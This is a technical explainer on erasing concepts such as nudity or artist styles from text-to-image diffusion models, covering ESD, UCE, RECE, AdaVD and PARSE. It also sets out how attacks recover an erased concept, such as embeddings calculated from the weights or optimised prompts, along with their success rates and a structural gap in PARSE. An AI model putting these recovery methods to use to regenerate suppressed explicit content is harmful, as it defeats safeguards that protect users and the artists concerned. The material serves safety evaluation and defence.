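# Iterative concept erasure in text-to-image models: how a concept is found, removed and bounded

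## How a concept is removed from an image model, and why one edit is not enough

Concept erasure is a group of techniques for changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one target concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a cartoon character, while everything else it can draw stays the same. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses "concept" broadly, to cover objects like the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstract notions like freedom and sensitive categories like violence. It also distinguishes erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Erasure does not require knowing which training images taught the model a concept, and nobody knows which of some two billion captioned images taught it what nudity looks like.

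Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an image model whose makers publicly released its weights (the numbers learned in training) in 2022. The first version came with a filter that blanked out unsafe images, but anyone running the code could delete it. For version 2.0, the makers removed explicit images from the training data and trained the model again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Editing the weights of a finished model takes between a second and an hour, and leaves no separate filter for a user to switch off.

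### From prompt to image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, a little or a lot depending on a time step $t$, and the network has to predict the noise that went in. With $x_t$ for the noisy image, $c$ for the text that goes with it and $\theta$ for the network's weights, training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

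To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats, often for about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network compresses images and restores them to full size, and a second, the U-Net, denoises the compressed version.

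The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually that of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to match one with the other. The encoder turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and these lists make up the text embedding. The U-Net reads it in its cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes a query $q$ from every region of the unfinished image, and a key and a value from each piece of text:

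$$k = W_k c,\qquad v = W_v c,\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^T}{\sqrt d}\right)v,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The match between query and key settles how much a word affects a region, and the value settles what the word contributes there. In this design the text acts on the image only through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, so anyone who rewrites them changes what words do to pictures.

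One more ingredient matters for erasure. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right],\qquad \alpha>1.$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and flipping its sign pushes the image away from the prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used this to steer images away from unsafe content as they form. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so a user with the code can remove it.

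An edit to the weights needs something for the model to do when it meets the target. The anchor is the harmless concept or prompt whose behaviour replaces the target's: "art" for a painter's name, say, or an empty prompt for nudity. (Which anchor one picks affects what happens to nearby concepts.) Many methods also take a retain set, a list of concepts or prompts on which the edited model must behave as before. Xie and colleagues give a common way to enforce it, an extra term in the loss that penalises any difference between the old and new noise predictions on retained prompts:

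$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\in C_{\text{retain}}}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)\|_2^2\right],$$

with $\theta^*$ for the original weights.

### ESD: training the model away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Its starting point is a statement about probabilities. The new model should produce an image $x$ less often the more strongly the old model associates that image with the concept $c$:

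$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets how hard to push. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule, turns this into a recipe for noise predictions, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out as a squared-error loss. With $n_0$ for the original model's prediction without a prompt and $n_c$ for its prediction when the prompt names the concept, the loss is

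$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\Big(n_0-\eta\,[n_c-n_0]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term inside the norm is what the model under training predicts when the prompt names the concept. The large round bracket is the target, or anchor, calculated with a frozen copy of the original model. It is the prediction with an empty prompt, minus $\eta$ times the change that naming the concept would make, so the target moves away from the concept. Training needs no photographs because the model generates its own half-finished images to train on. The original method takes 1,000 training steps and has no retain set.

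ESD comes in two forms. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends mostly on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. This suits the removal of an artist's style. ESD-u trains every layer except those and acts on the visual concept however the prompt is worded, so it works better for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes, one model per class, and checked the output with an image classifier. The results were good but incomplete. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the classifier still recognised 54.2% of churches because the edit had removed the crosses and not the buildings. Accuracy on the nine classes that were not meant to be erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

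Making the edit stronger does not solve this. With nudity as the target, $\eta=1$ erased 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 3 erased 88% and reduced accuracy by 14%. Even $\eta=10$ erased only 92%, and the accuracy loss more than doubled to 34%.

### UCE: rewriting two matrices by formula

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat $W_k$ and $W_v$ as ordinary linear maps and solve for new ones. In the version that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use, $E$ is the set of embeddings to erase, $P$ is the retain set and $c_i^*$ is the anchor for $c_i$. Write $a_i=W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$ for the anchor's old output and $\Delta=W-W^{\text{old}}$ for the change to the matrix.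 The new matrix $W$ then minimises

$$\sum_{E}\|Wc_i-a_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{P}\|\Delta c_j\|^2+\lambda_2\|\Delta\|_F^2 .$$

The first sum sends each target to the output that its anchor used to give. The second holds the retained concepts where they were. The third keeps the whole matrix close to the old one, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two kinds of preservation count. Everything is a sum of squares, so setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation with one solution:

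$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The two large brackets differ only in their first sums. For an embedding unrelated to the targets, they cancel and leave the old matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that the $\lambda_2$ term also guarantees that the inverse exists. Without it, the matrix would not be invertible, because a few dozen concepts cannot span an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions.

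Gong and colleagues timed the UCE edit at 1.2 seconds on a single graphics card, against roughly an hour for ESD. It changes 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters. On the same ten object classes, UCE cut accuracy on the erased class to 2.6% and left accuracy on the other classes at 79.8%, slightly higher than before the edit. Erasing 100 artists at once did little harm to general image quality, but erasing 500 severely degraded it. Both ESD and UCE are still standard baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, which is partly why it is still used. Settings vary between papers, however. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD for 200 steps per concept at ten times the original learning rate, so ESD results in recent tables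 may not reflect the 2023 settings.

### What one pass leaves behind

The UCE formula itself shows why a remainder is likely. Take the simplest case, with one target $c$, one anchor $c^*$ and no retain set. For any embedding $x$, the solution reduces to

$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}x+\frac{c^Tx}{\|c\|^2+\lambda_2}\,W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

The edit shifts the output for every embedding in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the embedding's overlap with $c$. The output for "nudity" moves almost all the way to the anchor. The output for a prompt that overlaps only slightly with $c$ hardly changes, even if that prompt reliably leads to nude figures.

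A worse problem is that a different embedding can still reach the erased concept. The full solution always has the form $W=W^{\text{old}}A$, with the same square matrix $A$ in every edited layer. Unless $A$ happens to have no inverse, the edited layers respond to the embedding $A^{-1}c$ exactly as the original layers responded to $c$. There may be no ordinary sentence that produces this embedding, but someone with the weights can feed it in directly.

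Gong and colleagues found that a UCE-edited model drew landscapes and other unrelated scenes when given the prompt "nudity", but drew nudes again when given an embedding they had calculated from the old and new matrices. A residual embedding is a text embedding that still makes an edited model produce the target. The group's method, RECE, finds these embeddings and erases them in turn.

The part of a concept that an edit leaves behind also shows up with prompts that weren't written to recover it, such as those in the I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) test set. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P by searching Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They kept the prompts that real users had typed, 4,703 after removing duplicates. Only 1.5% of these prompts have toxic wording, so I2P is a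 fair test of whether an edit still works when the prompt doesn't name the concept.

Gong and colleagues generated one image per prompt and checked the images with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. It found 646 exposed parts in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 186 after UCE. These counts may overstate the amount of nudity, because NudeNet's categories include feet.

| Model | All detections | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | Feet, bellies, armpits |
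|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 342 |
| After ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 88 |
| After UCE | 186 | 75 | 111 |

More than half of the 646 detections are of feet, bellies and armpits, which most people would not call nudity. Even with those left out, a quarter of the more explicit detections remain after UCE. UCE did worse in a newer test, *ScaleErasure* (2026), which applied the same edits to an autoregressive image model, a type that builds a picture up from coarse to fine instead of denoising it. The total fell from 1,042 to 646 after UCE (the match with the earlier 646 is a coincidence), almost entirely because fewer armpits were detected. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303.

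Deliberate attacks bring back an erased concept much more often than ordinary prompts do. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Gong and colleagues took 143 I2P prompts that produce strong nudity and tried three published attacks on each edited model. Two of them, UnlearnDiff and P4D, use the model's weights, and they succeeded against UCE in about 80% of cases and against ESD-u in about 65%. The third, Ring-A-Bell, has no access to the weights and succeeded in 33% of cases against UCE and 70% against ESD-u. These results contradict the original ESD paper's claim that a user could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) measured a success rate of 44% for nudity on an ESD model before any further training, and 87% under P4D.

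### Reading the numbers

These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because they depend on how the detector is used. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score to count. Gong and colleagues used 0.6 for their I2P counts and 0.45 for the attacks. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also uses 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives. Some papers count images and others count body parts. ESD-u's reported reduction in nudity on the I2P prompts is therefore 83% in its own paper, 64% in the UCE paper and 81% in Gong and colleagues' table.

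NudeNet can flag many images that contain no nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a set of 118 cases in which NudeNet flagged 36, while a stricter protocol that requires recognisable anatomy found none. Armour, puppets, male torsos and blurred patches can all trigger the detector. *TEA* (2026) ran NudeNet and a second safety classifier, LlavaGuard, on the same images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer and more photorealistic model. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them and LlavaGuard 11.5%. In a manual check of 1,800 detected items, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found missed nudity as well as false detections. A count of 186 is therefore only a rough index. The revived images and the gap between ordinary prompts and attacks are more reliable evidence that one pass is not enough.

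Two further measures track how the edit affected everything else. Researchers usually compute both on images made from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score depends on the angle between them. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the score for judging captions, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives its formula as $2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$. Erasure papers scale it differently. Reported scores for ESD models include 30.45, 0.304 and 0.1585, of which the first two are probably the same quantity, differing by a factor of 100.

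FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, pass both sets through an image-recognition network, take the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of its internal features for each set, and compute

$$\text{FID}=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

where the subscript $w$ marks the reference set. Lower is better, but everything depends on what the reference is. The UCE paper gives both versions for one nudity-edited model: 14.84 against real photographs and 1.82 against images from the unedited Stable Diffusion. The first figure means that the pictures are about as lifelike as before, since the unedited model scores 14.49. The second means that they have hardly changed. Gong and colleagues report the second kind, which gives ESD-u a 3.73, whereas *Erased but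 Recoverable* has ESD at 32.98 in its own set-up. Anyone who put those two side by side would conclude that ESD had become almost nine times worse. FID values from different papers cannot be compared, and even within one paper it pays to check the reference.

### The erasure loop

If one edit leaves residual embeddings, the obvious response is to look for them and edit again. An erasure loop does this in four steps:

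1. Search the edited model for inputs that might still produce the target concept.
2. Check whether they do, for example by generating images and running a detector over them.
3. Suppress what turned up, with another edit or more training.
4. Repeat from the first step, or stop.

Methods differ in how they carry out each step, and some skip the check and run a fixed number of rounds. The search can be a calculation on the matrices, an attack on the model or an inspection of its images. Many loops reuse ESD or UCE for the third step with little or no change.

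If the loop stops too early, an input that the search missed can still produce the concept, while the model's owner believes it is gone. If the loop runs too long, each extra round damages abilities that nobody asked to remove. For example, a stronger push against nudity made the ESD models worse at drawing ordinary objects. The stopping rule has to avoid both failures using the instruments described above. A detector that mistakes armour for nudity will keep the loop running after the nudity is gone, and one that misses nudity will end it too soon.

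## Loops that edit the model by linear algebra

RECE, the loop that Gong and colleagues published in 2024, works only on the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. It uses no images while it runs, and every step has an exact formula. This makes it fast and lets us calculate what happens to a concept from one round to the next.

### How RECE searches

The loop begins with an ordinary UCE edit, which replaces each old matrix $W_i^{\text{old}}$ with a new one, $W_i^{\text{new}}$. The index $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices in the U-Net. Let $c$ be the embedding of the target, say "nudity". RECE now looks for another embedding, $c'$, that makes the new matrices behave as the old ones did when they received $c$:

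$$\min_{c'}\ \Big\{\lambda\,\|c'\|^2+\sum_i \big\|W_i^{\text{old}}c-W_i^{\text{new}}c'\big\|^2\Big\} .$$

The same text embedding feeds every layer, so a single $c'$ has to serve for all the matrices at once. The first term is a penalty on the length of $c'$. The whole expression is a sum of squares, as in UCE, so it has one minimum, where the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}\big(W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big)+\lambda c'=0 .$$

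Solving for $c'$ gives the residual embedding directly:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c .$$

RECE then applies the UCE formula to $c'$ as a new target, updates the matrices and searches again. Gong and colleagues looked at what the embeddings and edited models produced and settled on three rounds for nudity, two for a longer list of unsafe themes, and one for an artist's style or an object.

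Gong and colleagues added the length penalty because the first version of the loop, which erased an unpenalised $c'$, made the model worse at drawing things unrelated to nudity. The penalty is based on the fact that erasing a zero vector with the UCE formula changes nothing, because the two large brackets become identical and cancel. They also prove an upper bound on how much an edit can change the response to any other embedding. The bound contains the factor $\|(c^*-c')c'^T\|^2$, where $c^*$ is the anchor, so it shrinks to zero as $c'$ gets shorter.

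As Gong and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, ordinary images stayed closer to the original model's and matched their captions better, while the number of nude body parts rose and fell without a steady trend. One would expect a larger penalty to leave more nudity, because the bound applies to every embedding, including the target's, and doesn't separate harm to other concepts from the erasure itself.

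### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. The model has one matrix, which starts as the identity, so the output initially equals the input. The target is $(1,0)$, the anchor's output is zero, there is no retain set, and both penalties (UCE's $\lambda_2$ and RECE's $\lambda$) are 0.1. Each pass starts from the current weights.

The first edit minimises $\|Wc\|^2+0.1\|W-I\|_F^2$, and the answer is

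$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1/1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.091 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The response to the target falls from 1 to about 0.09. Without the length penalty, the search then returns $(11,0)$, which is the target multiplied by eleven. The edited matrix maps this to $(1,0)$, which fully restores the concept.

With the penalty, the search returns $(0.84,0)$, which points the same way but is too short to restore anything in this example, because the edited matrix turns it into $(0.076,0)$. In the real model, however, Gong and colleagues found that the penalised embedding still produced nude images. Erasing $(0.84,0)$ multiplies the first entry of the matrix by $0.1/(0.84^2+0.1)\approx0.124$, and the response to the target drops to about 0.011.

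| | Response to the target $(1,0)$ | Response to a neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$ | Multiple of the target that restores it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| After the first edit | 0.091 | (0.073, 0.6) | 11 |
| After the second | 0.011 | (0.009, 0.6) | 89 |
| After the third | 0.010 | (0.008, 0.6) | 100 |

The third pass achieves almost nothing because the penalised search returns shorter vectors as the response weakens (0.84, then 0.11), and erasing a short vector does little. The penalty therefore automatically limits the edits more with each pass.

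The unpenalised vector $(11,0)$ has the opposite problem. UCE weights each target in proportion to its squared length, so this vector gets 121 times the weight of the original target. This would reduce the relative weight of any retained concepts, which is a plausible reason for the damage Gong and colleagues saw.

The neighbour starts with length 1, at an angle of 37 degrees to the target. The first edit removes nearly all of its first coordinate, which shortens it to 0.60 and turns it by 46 degrees. This edit causes nearly all of the harm to the neighbour, and the loop adds very little.

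Adding the neighbour to the retain set, with the weight of 0.1 that Gong and colleagues use, helps only partly. The neighbour's output becomes $(0.29,0.6)$, and the response to the target rises to 0.13. Worse, a third concept at $(0,1)$, which the plain edit left unchanged, now comes out as $(0.31,1)$, with some of the target mixed in. The 2026 paper *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* attributes the imprecision of such edits, and the damage they do to other concepts, to the geometric limits of adding a correction to a matrix.

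As the last column of the table shows, when $\lambda_2$ is above zero, the edits in this example shrink the target's direction but never delete it, however many rounds are run. Some multiple of the target therefore always brings the concept back. The required multiple grows with each round, until the resulting vector is far longer than any a text encoder would produce from a sentence.

There is a second limit, which concerns direction. In the example every vector the search returns lies along the target's own axis. This is not just because the example is so small. For one target and one anchor, and with no length penalty, the algebra of the UCE solution gives

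$$c'=c+\alpha(c-c^*)$$

for some number $\alpha$, whatever the retain set. The residual embedding is the target, pushed further away from the anchor. Later rounds stay in the plane of $c$ and $c^*$ as well. The length penalty lets the answer drift off that plane, but the search still has only one aim, which is to reproduce the response to one particular embedding. It has no way to look for an unrelated phrase that also leads to nude figures.

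### What RECE achieves in practice

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Gong and colleagues counted 66 exposed body parts after RECE, compared with 186 after UCE. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits, the counts are 18 for RECE and 75 for UCE. The remaining nudity is unevenly split between male and female. The whole edit takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE alone. Image quality is slightly worse, with an FID against the unedited model's images of 2.82, up from 1.82 for UCE but still below ESD-u's 3.73.

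The loop also helps erase objects and artistic styles, but its effect on other concepts varies. Gong and colleagues applied RECE only to the five object classes that UCE had not already reduced to zero. RECE lowered the recognition rate for churches from 8.4% to 2.0%, and for garbage trucks from 14.8% to zero. Both edits used a weak length penalty of 0.001. The church edit did not reduce accuracy on the other nine classes, but the garbage truck edit reduced it from 78.7% to 65.4%. For Van Gogh's style, RECE's pictures differed more from the originals than UCE's did (0.31 against 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference), but RECE also changed other artists' pictures slightly more (0.08 against 0.05).

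RECE reduced the average attack success rate to 47.89%, from 64.32% for UCE. Ring-A-Bell succeeded in only 13% of cases, but UnlearnDiff and P4D, the two attacks that use the model's weights, each succeeded in about 65%, much the same as against ESD-u.

The narrow search probably explains a good part of this. Both successful attacks look for prompts, so they don't need the very long vectors in the worked example. They can use any wording that leads to nudity, including wording that overlaps little with the embeddings RECE erased.

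Newer tests also support running the loop. *Empty SPACE* applied UCE and RECE to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the share of images containing nudity. On I2P's nudity prompts, the share was 39.4% with UCE and 17.6% with RECE. Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, it was 65.3% with UCE and 17.9% with RECE.

The paper's own method, SPACE, also repeats a formula many times, but it doesn't search for residual embeddings. It adds a penalty on the absolute size of every matrix entry to the UCE objective. The penalty rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE alternates a gradient step with a step that shrinks every entry and sets the smallest to zero. A thousand of these updates take under two minutes. In its strong setting, SPACE reduced the I2P figure to 2.8%, far below RECE's, but it did worse than RECE under Ring-A-Bell, at 24.5%. Without the penalty, the same number of updates did not erase Van Gogh's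 style, which showed that the gain comes from the sparse matrix rather than the repetition. Repeating an edit therefore doesn't help by itself, and RECE benefits from its rounds because each one has a new target.

### Deleting a direction instead of shrinking it

UCE shrinks a direction, which can then be scaled up again. One could instead remove the direction altogether, which in the two-dimensional example means replacing the 0.091 with 0. The resulting matrix has no inverse, and multiplying the target by eleven or eighty-nine still gives zero.

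Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, do this to the values inside the cross-attention layers. They leave the keys alone, because those mostly affect the layout of the picture. For each piece of the prompt, with value vector $v$, their method AdaVD takes the target's value vector $v_t$ and subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along it:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\delta\,\frac{v_t^Tv}{v_t^Tv_t}\,v_t .$$

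With $\delta=1$ this is an exact projection, and nothing along $v_t$ survives. That would also cut into related concepts, as it does to the neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$, so Wang and colleagues let $\delta$ depend on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\delta=\frac{s}{1+e^{-p(\cos(v_t,v)-\epsilon)}} .$$

The subtraction fades out below the threshold $\epsilon$ and reaches its full strength $s$ above it. The setting $p$ controls how sharply the subtraction switches between the two. To erase several targets at once, the method removes the subspace that their value vectors span.

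AdaVD changes other content very little. After it erased Snoopy, the FID between old and new pictures of Mickey Mouse was 5.72. The next best method scored 33.06, and another scored 118.01. By CLIP score, AdaVD erased Snoopy at least as thoroughly as the other methods did. It is slower, taking 1.8 seconds per image instead of 0.9. Because $\delta$ changes with each prompt, the subtraction has to happen during generation, so it is as easy to remove as Safe Latent Diffusion.

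*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) keeps the same calculation but subtracts a different direction. Its method, CARE, measures how the values of a set of retained concepts vary together and gives less weight to the components those concepts depend on.

Still, deleting a concept can require deleting more than one direction. The idea of deleting directions in a loop comes from research on language models. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used a method called iterative nullspace projection to remove information about gender from word vectors. The method first trains a linear classifier to tell "male" words from "female" ones. It then projects all the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the classifier gives no score either way. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors often still does better than chance, so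 the method repeats both steps until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the gender of 85% of the words. Each round removed only the information that the best remaining linear classifier used, so a nonlinear classifier could use what was left.

Later work showed that linear erasure doesn't need a loop. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found in its 2022 comparison that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) gave a formula that provably defeats every linear classifier in a single step. The formula gives all the classes the same average vector, which is the exact condition under which a linear classifier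 can learn nothing. It does this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors possible for a linear map plus a constant shift.

However, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept after LEACE, and tests for this. A U-Net processes text embeddings very nonlinearly, and nobody has found a comparable condition that would prevent it from recovering a concept from them, so loops for image models still have to search.

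### PARSE: a wider search with a protected space

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, July 2026) introduces PARSE, which combines these techniques. Like AdaVD, it projects directions out of the value space. Unlike RECE, it begins by searching the whole vocabulary for words that lead to the target, and it protects a retained space exactly.

The vocabulary search starts with a calculation done once per model. For each token (a word or word fragment in the text encoder's vocabulary), PARSE forms a prompt such as "a photo of ..." and runs the U-Net with and without it. The difference between the two noise predictions is the direction in which the token steers the image, the same quantity that classifier-free guidance amplifies. PARSE averages the strength of this difference over the picture in each layer, joins the layers into one vector, and averages over several random starts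 and time steps to get a steering vector $S(v)$ for each token $v$. It also saves a few images per token. The whole calculation takes about 4.9 hours on a cluster of H100 graphics cards.

Given a target, PARSE ranks all tokens by the cosine similarity between their steering vectors and the target's, and keeps the top thousand or so. This list is too broad. For "apple", it might include "fruit", which steers the model in a similar way. PARSE therefore uses CLIP to check each token's saved images, and keeps only the tokens whose images consistently contain the target. These tokens form the erase bank, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain bank.

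PARSE then turns both banks into value vectors. Let the columns of $R$ be an orthonormal basis for the retained directions, so that $I-RR^T$ removes whatever lies in the retained space. PARSE applies this to the vectors in the erase bank, makes the results orthonormal, and calls the new basis $E$. The edit multiplies every value by

$$P=I-EE^T .$$

Because $E$ is orthogonal to $R$, $P$ leaves any vector in the retained space unchanged. This guarantee about the values is exact, whereas UCE weights its retain set against the other terms in its objective.

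After that the loop begins. It needs some example images of the target and runs for at most five rounds:

1. Apply $P$ to the values of the original model.
2. Use textual inversion on the edited model: adjust a text embedding for 1,000 steps until the model reproduces the example images. This gives a residual embedding (Saha and colleagues call it a trigger).
3. Convert it to a value vector $v$, scale that to length 1, and remove the parts that the two bases already cover:
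$$r=(I-RR^T)(I-EE^T)\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$
4. If the length of $r$ is above a threshold $\eta=0.6$, add the direction of $r$ to $E$ and recalculate $P$. Otherwise stop.

Read literally, the published algorithm returns the model from the start of the last round, so a direction found in round five would not be applied to the finished model. This matters only if the loop uses all five rounds. Saha and colleagues report that it usually settles within a few rounds and that an erasure takes 10.7 minutes on one H100.

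The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced the target. CCE is an attack that optimises an embedding from example images, much as textual inversion does.

| Target and test | No edit | UCE | RECE | AdaVD | PARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 65.2 | 23.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Nudity, CCE | 84.9 | 71.2 | 46.8 | 86.3 | 3.4 |
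| Nudity, UnlearnDiff | 82.2 | 70.9 | 54.0 | 71.9 | 5.4 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 89.9 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 70.4 | 2.7 |
| Van Gogh, ordinary prompts | 76.0 | 65.0 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Van Gogh, CCE | 65.5 | 76.6 | 55.3 | 74.8 | 6.0 |
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff | 83.0 | 89.9 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| Garbage truck, ordinary prompts | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Garbage truck, CCE | 97.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 8.6 |
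| Garbage truck, UnlearnDiff | 92.0 | 16.8 | 27.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 |

AdaVD's results are the clearest evidence that one direction is too few. The method does as well as PARSE on ordinary nudity prompts but offers no protection under CCE. RECE's extra rounds help with nudity and Van Gogh but not with garbage trucks, where UnlearnDiff succeeds more often against RECE than against UCE.

PARSE hardly affects ordinary images, with an FID of 14.24 after the nudity edit against 14.23 before. Saha and colleagues say the reference images come from the unedited model, but that model would then score close to zero, so the comparison is probably with real photographs. STEREO, a loop that uses adversarial training, comes closest to PARSE in resisting attacks, but its FID after erasing nudity is 16.71.

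When PARSE runs without its textual-inversion loop, CCE recovers nudity in 24% of cases instead of 3.4%. With the loop but without the vocabulary search, CCE succeeds in 64%, so the starting list of directions matters more than the rounds that follow it. Removing the protection of the retained space barely changes the attack figures but raises FID to 15.20.

These results are strong, but so far they come from one paper, and some of its supplementary data are unreliable. A supplementary comparison extends the tests to Monet and parachutes. For all eight rival methods, the success rates with ordinary prompts and under CCE match those for Van Gogh and garbage trucks, respectively, to the second decimal. ESD, for example, scores 2.21% with ordinary prompts and 27.20% under CCE for both painters. Eight methods would not produce identical numbers on different concepts, so some of the labels or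 figures must be wrong. The Monet and parachute results can't count as independent support until someone resolves the discrepancy. PARSE also has an advantage against CCE because CCE resembles the search inside PARSE's own loop, although UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell work differently and also fail against it.

### When the residual embedding lies in the retained space

PARSE adds only the part of a residual embedding that lies outside the retained space. If textual inversion finds an embedding whose value vector lies entirely inside that space, step 3 gives $r=0$ and PARSE adds nothing. The projection leaves the vector unchanged, so the embedding still produces the target. The loop also stops because the residual is below the threshold, just as it does when the concept really is gone.

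Lowering $\eta$ would not help, since zero is below any threshold. A partial overlap causes a milder form of the same problem. If a unit vector has a component of length 0.5 outside the two bases and the rest is retained, PARSE ignores the vector at $\eta=0.6$. Even with a lower threshold, it would remove only the outside component, leaving the retained component, which has 87% of the original length.

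In the two-dimensional example, the target stays at $(1,0)$ and the neighbour, at $(0.8,0.6)$, is in the retained space. PARSE can then remove only the part of the target that lies along $(0.6,-0.8)$. The projection leaves the neighbour unchanged and moves the target to $(0.64,0.48)$. The target keeps 80% of its original length but now points in exactly the same direction as the neighbour, so the neighbour has in effect become the anchor. This is fine when a garbage truck turns into a tow truck, but more concerning when the target is nudity and the retained neighbour is a word whose images are nearly nude.

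A retained space also contains every linear combination of the value vectors of the concepts chosen to be kept, so a harmful combination of harmless words is protected along with the words themselves. PARSE's retain bank holds about 40,000 tokens on average. Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so the value vectors in any one layer can span at most 768 dimensions, and 40,000 of them would normally span all 768. In that case $I-RR^T$ would reduce every target to zero, and PARSE could not erase anything. Since it evidently does erase, the basis it uses must be smaller than the span of the full bank, but the published algorithm has no step that reduces it. Anyone reproducing PARSE would have to choose how many directions to keep, which determines both how much the method protects and how much room it leaves for the target to return.

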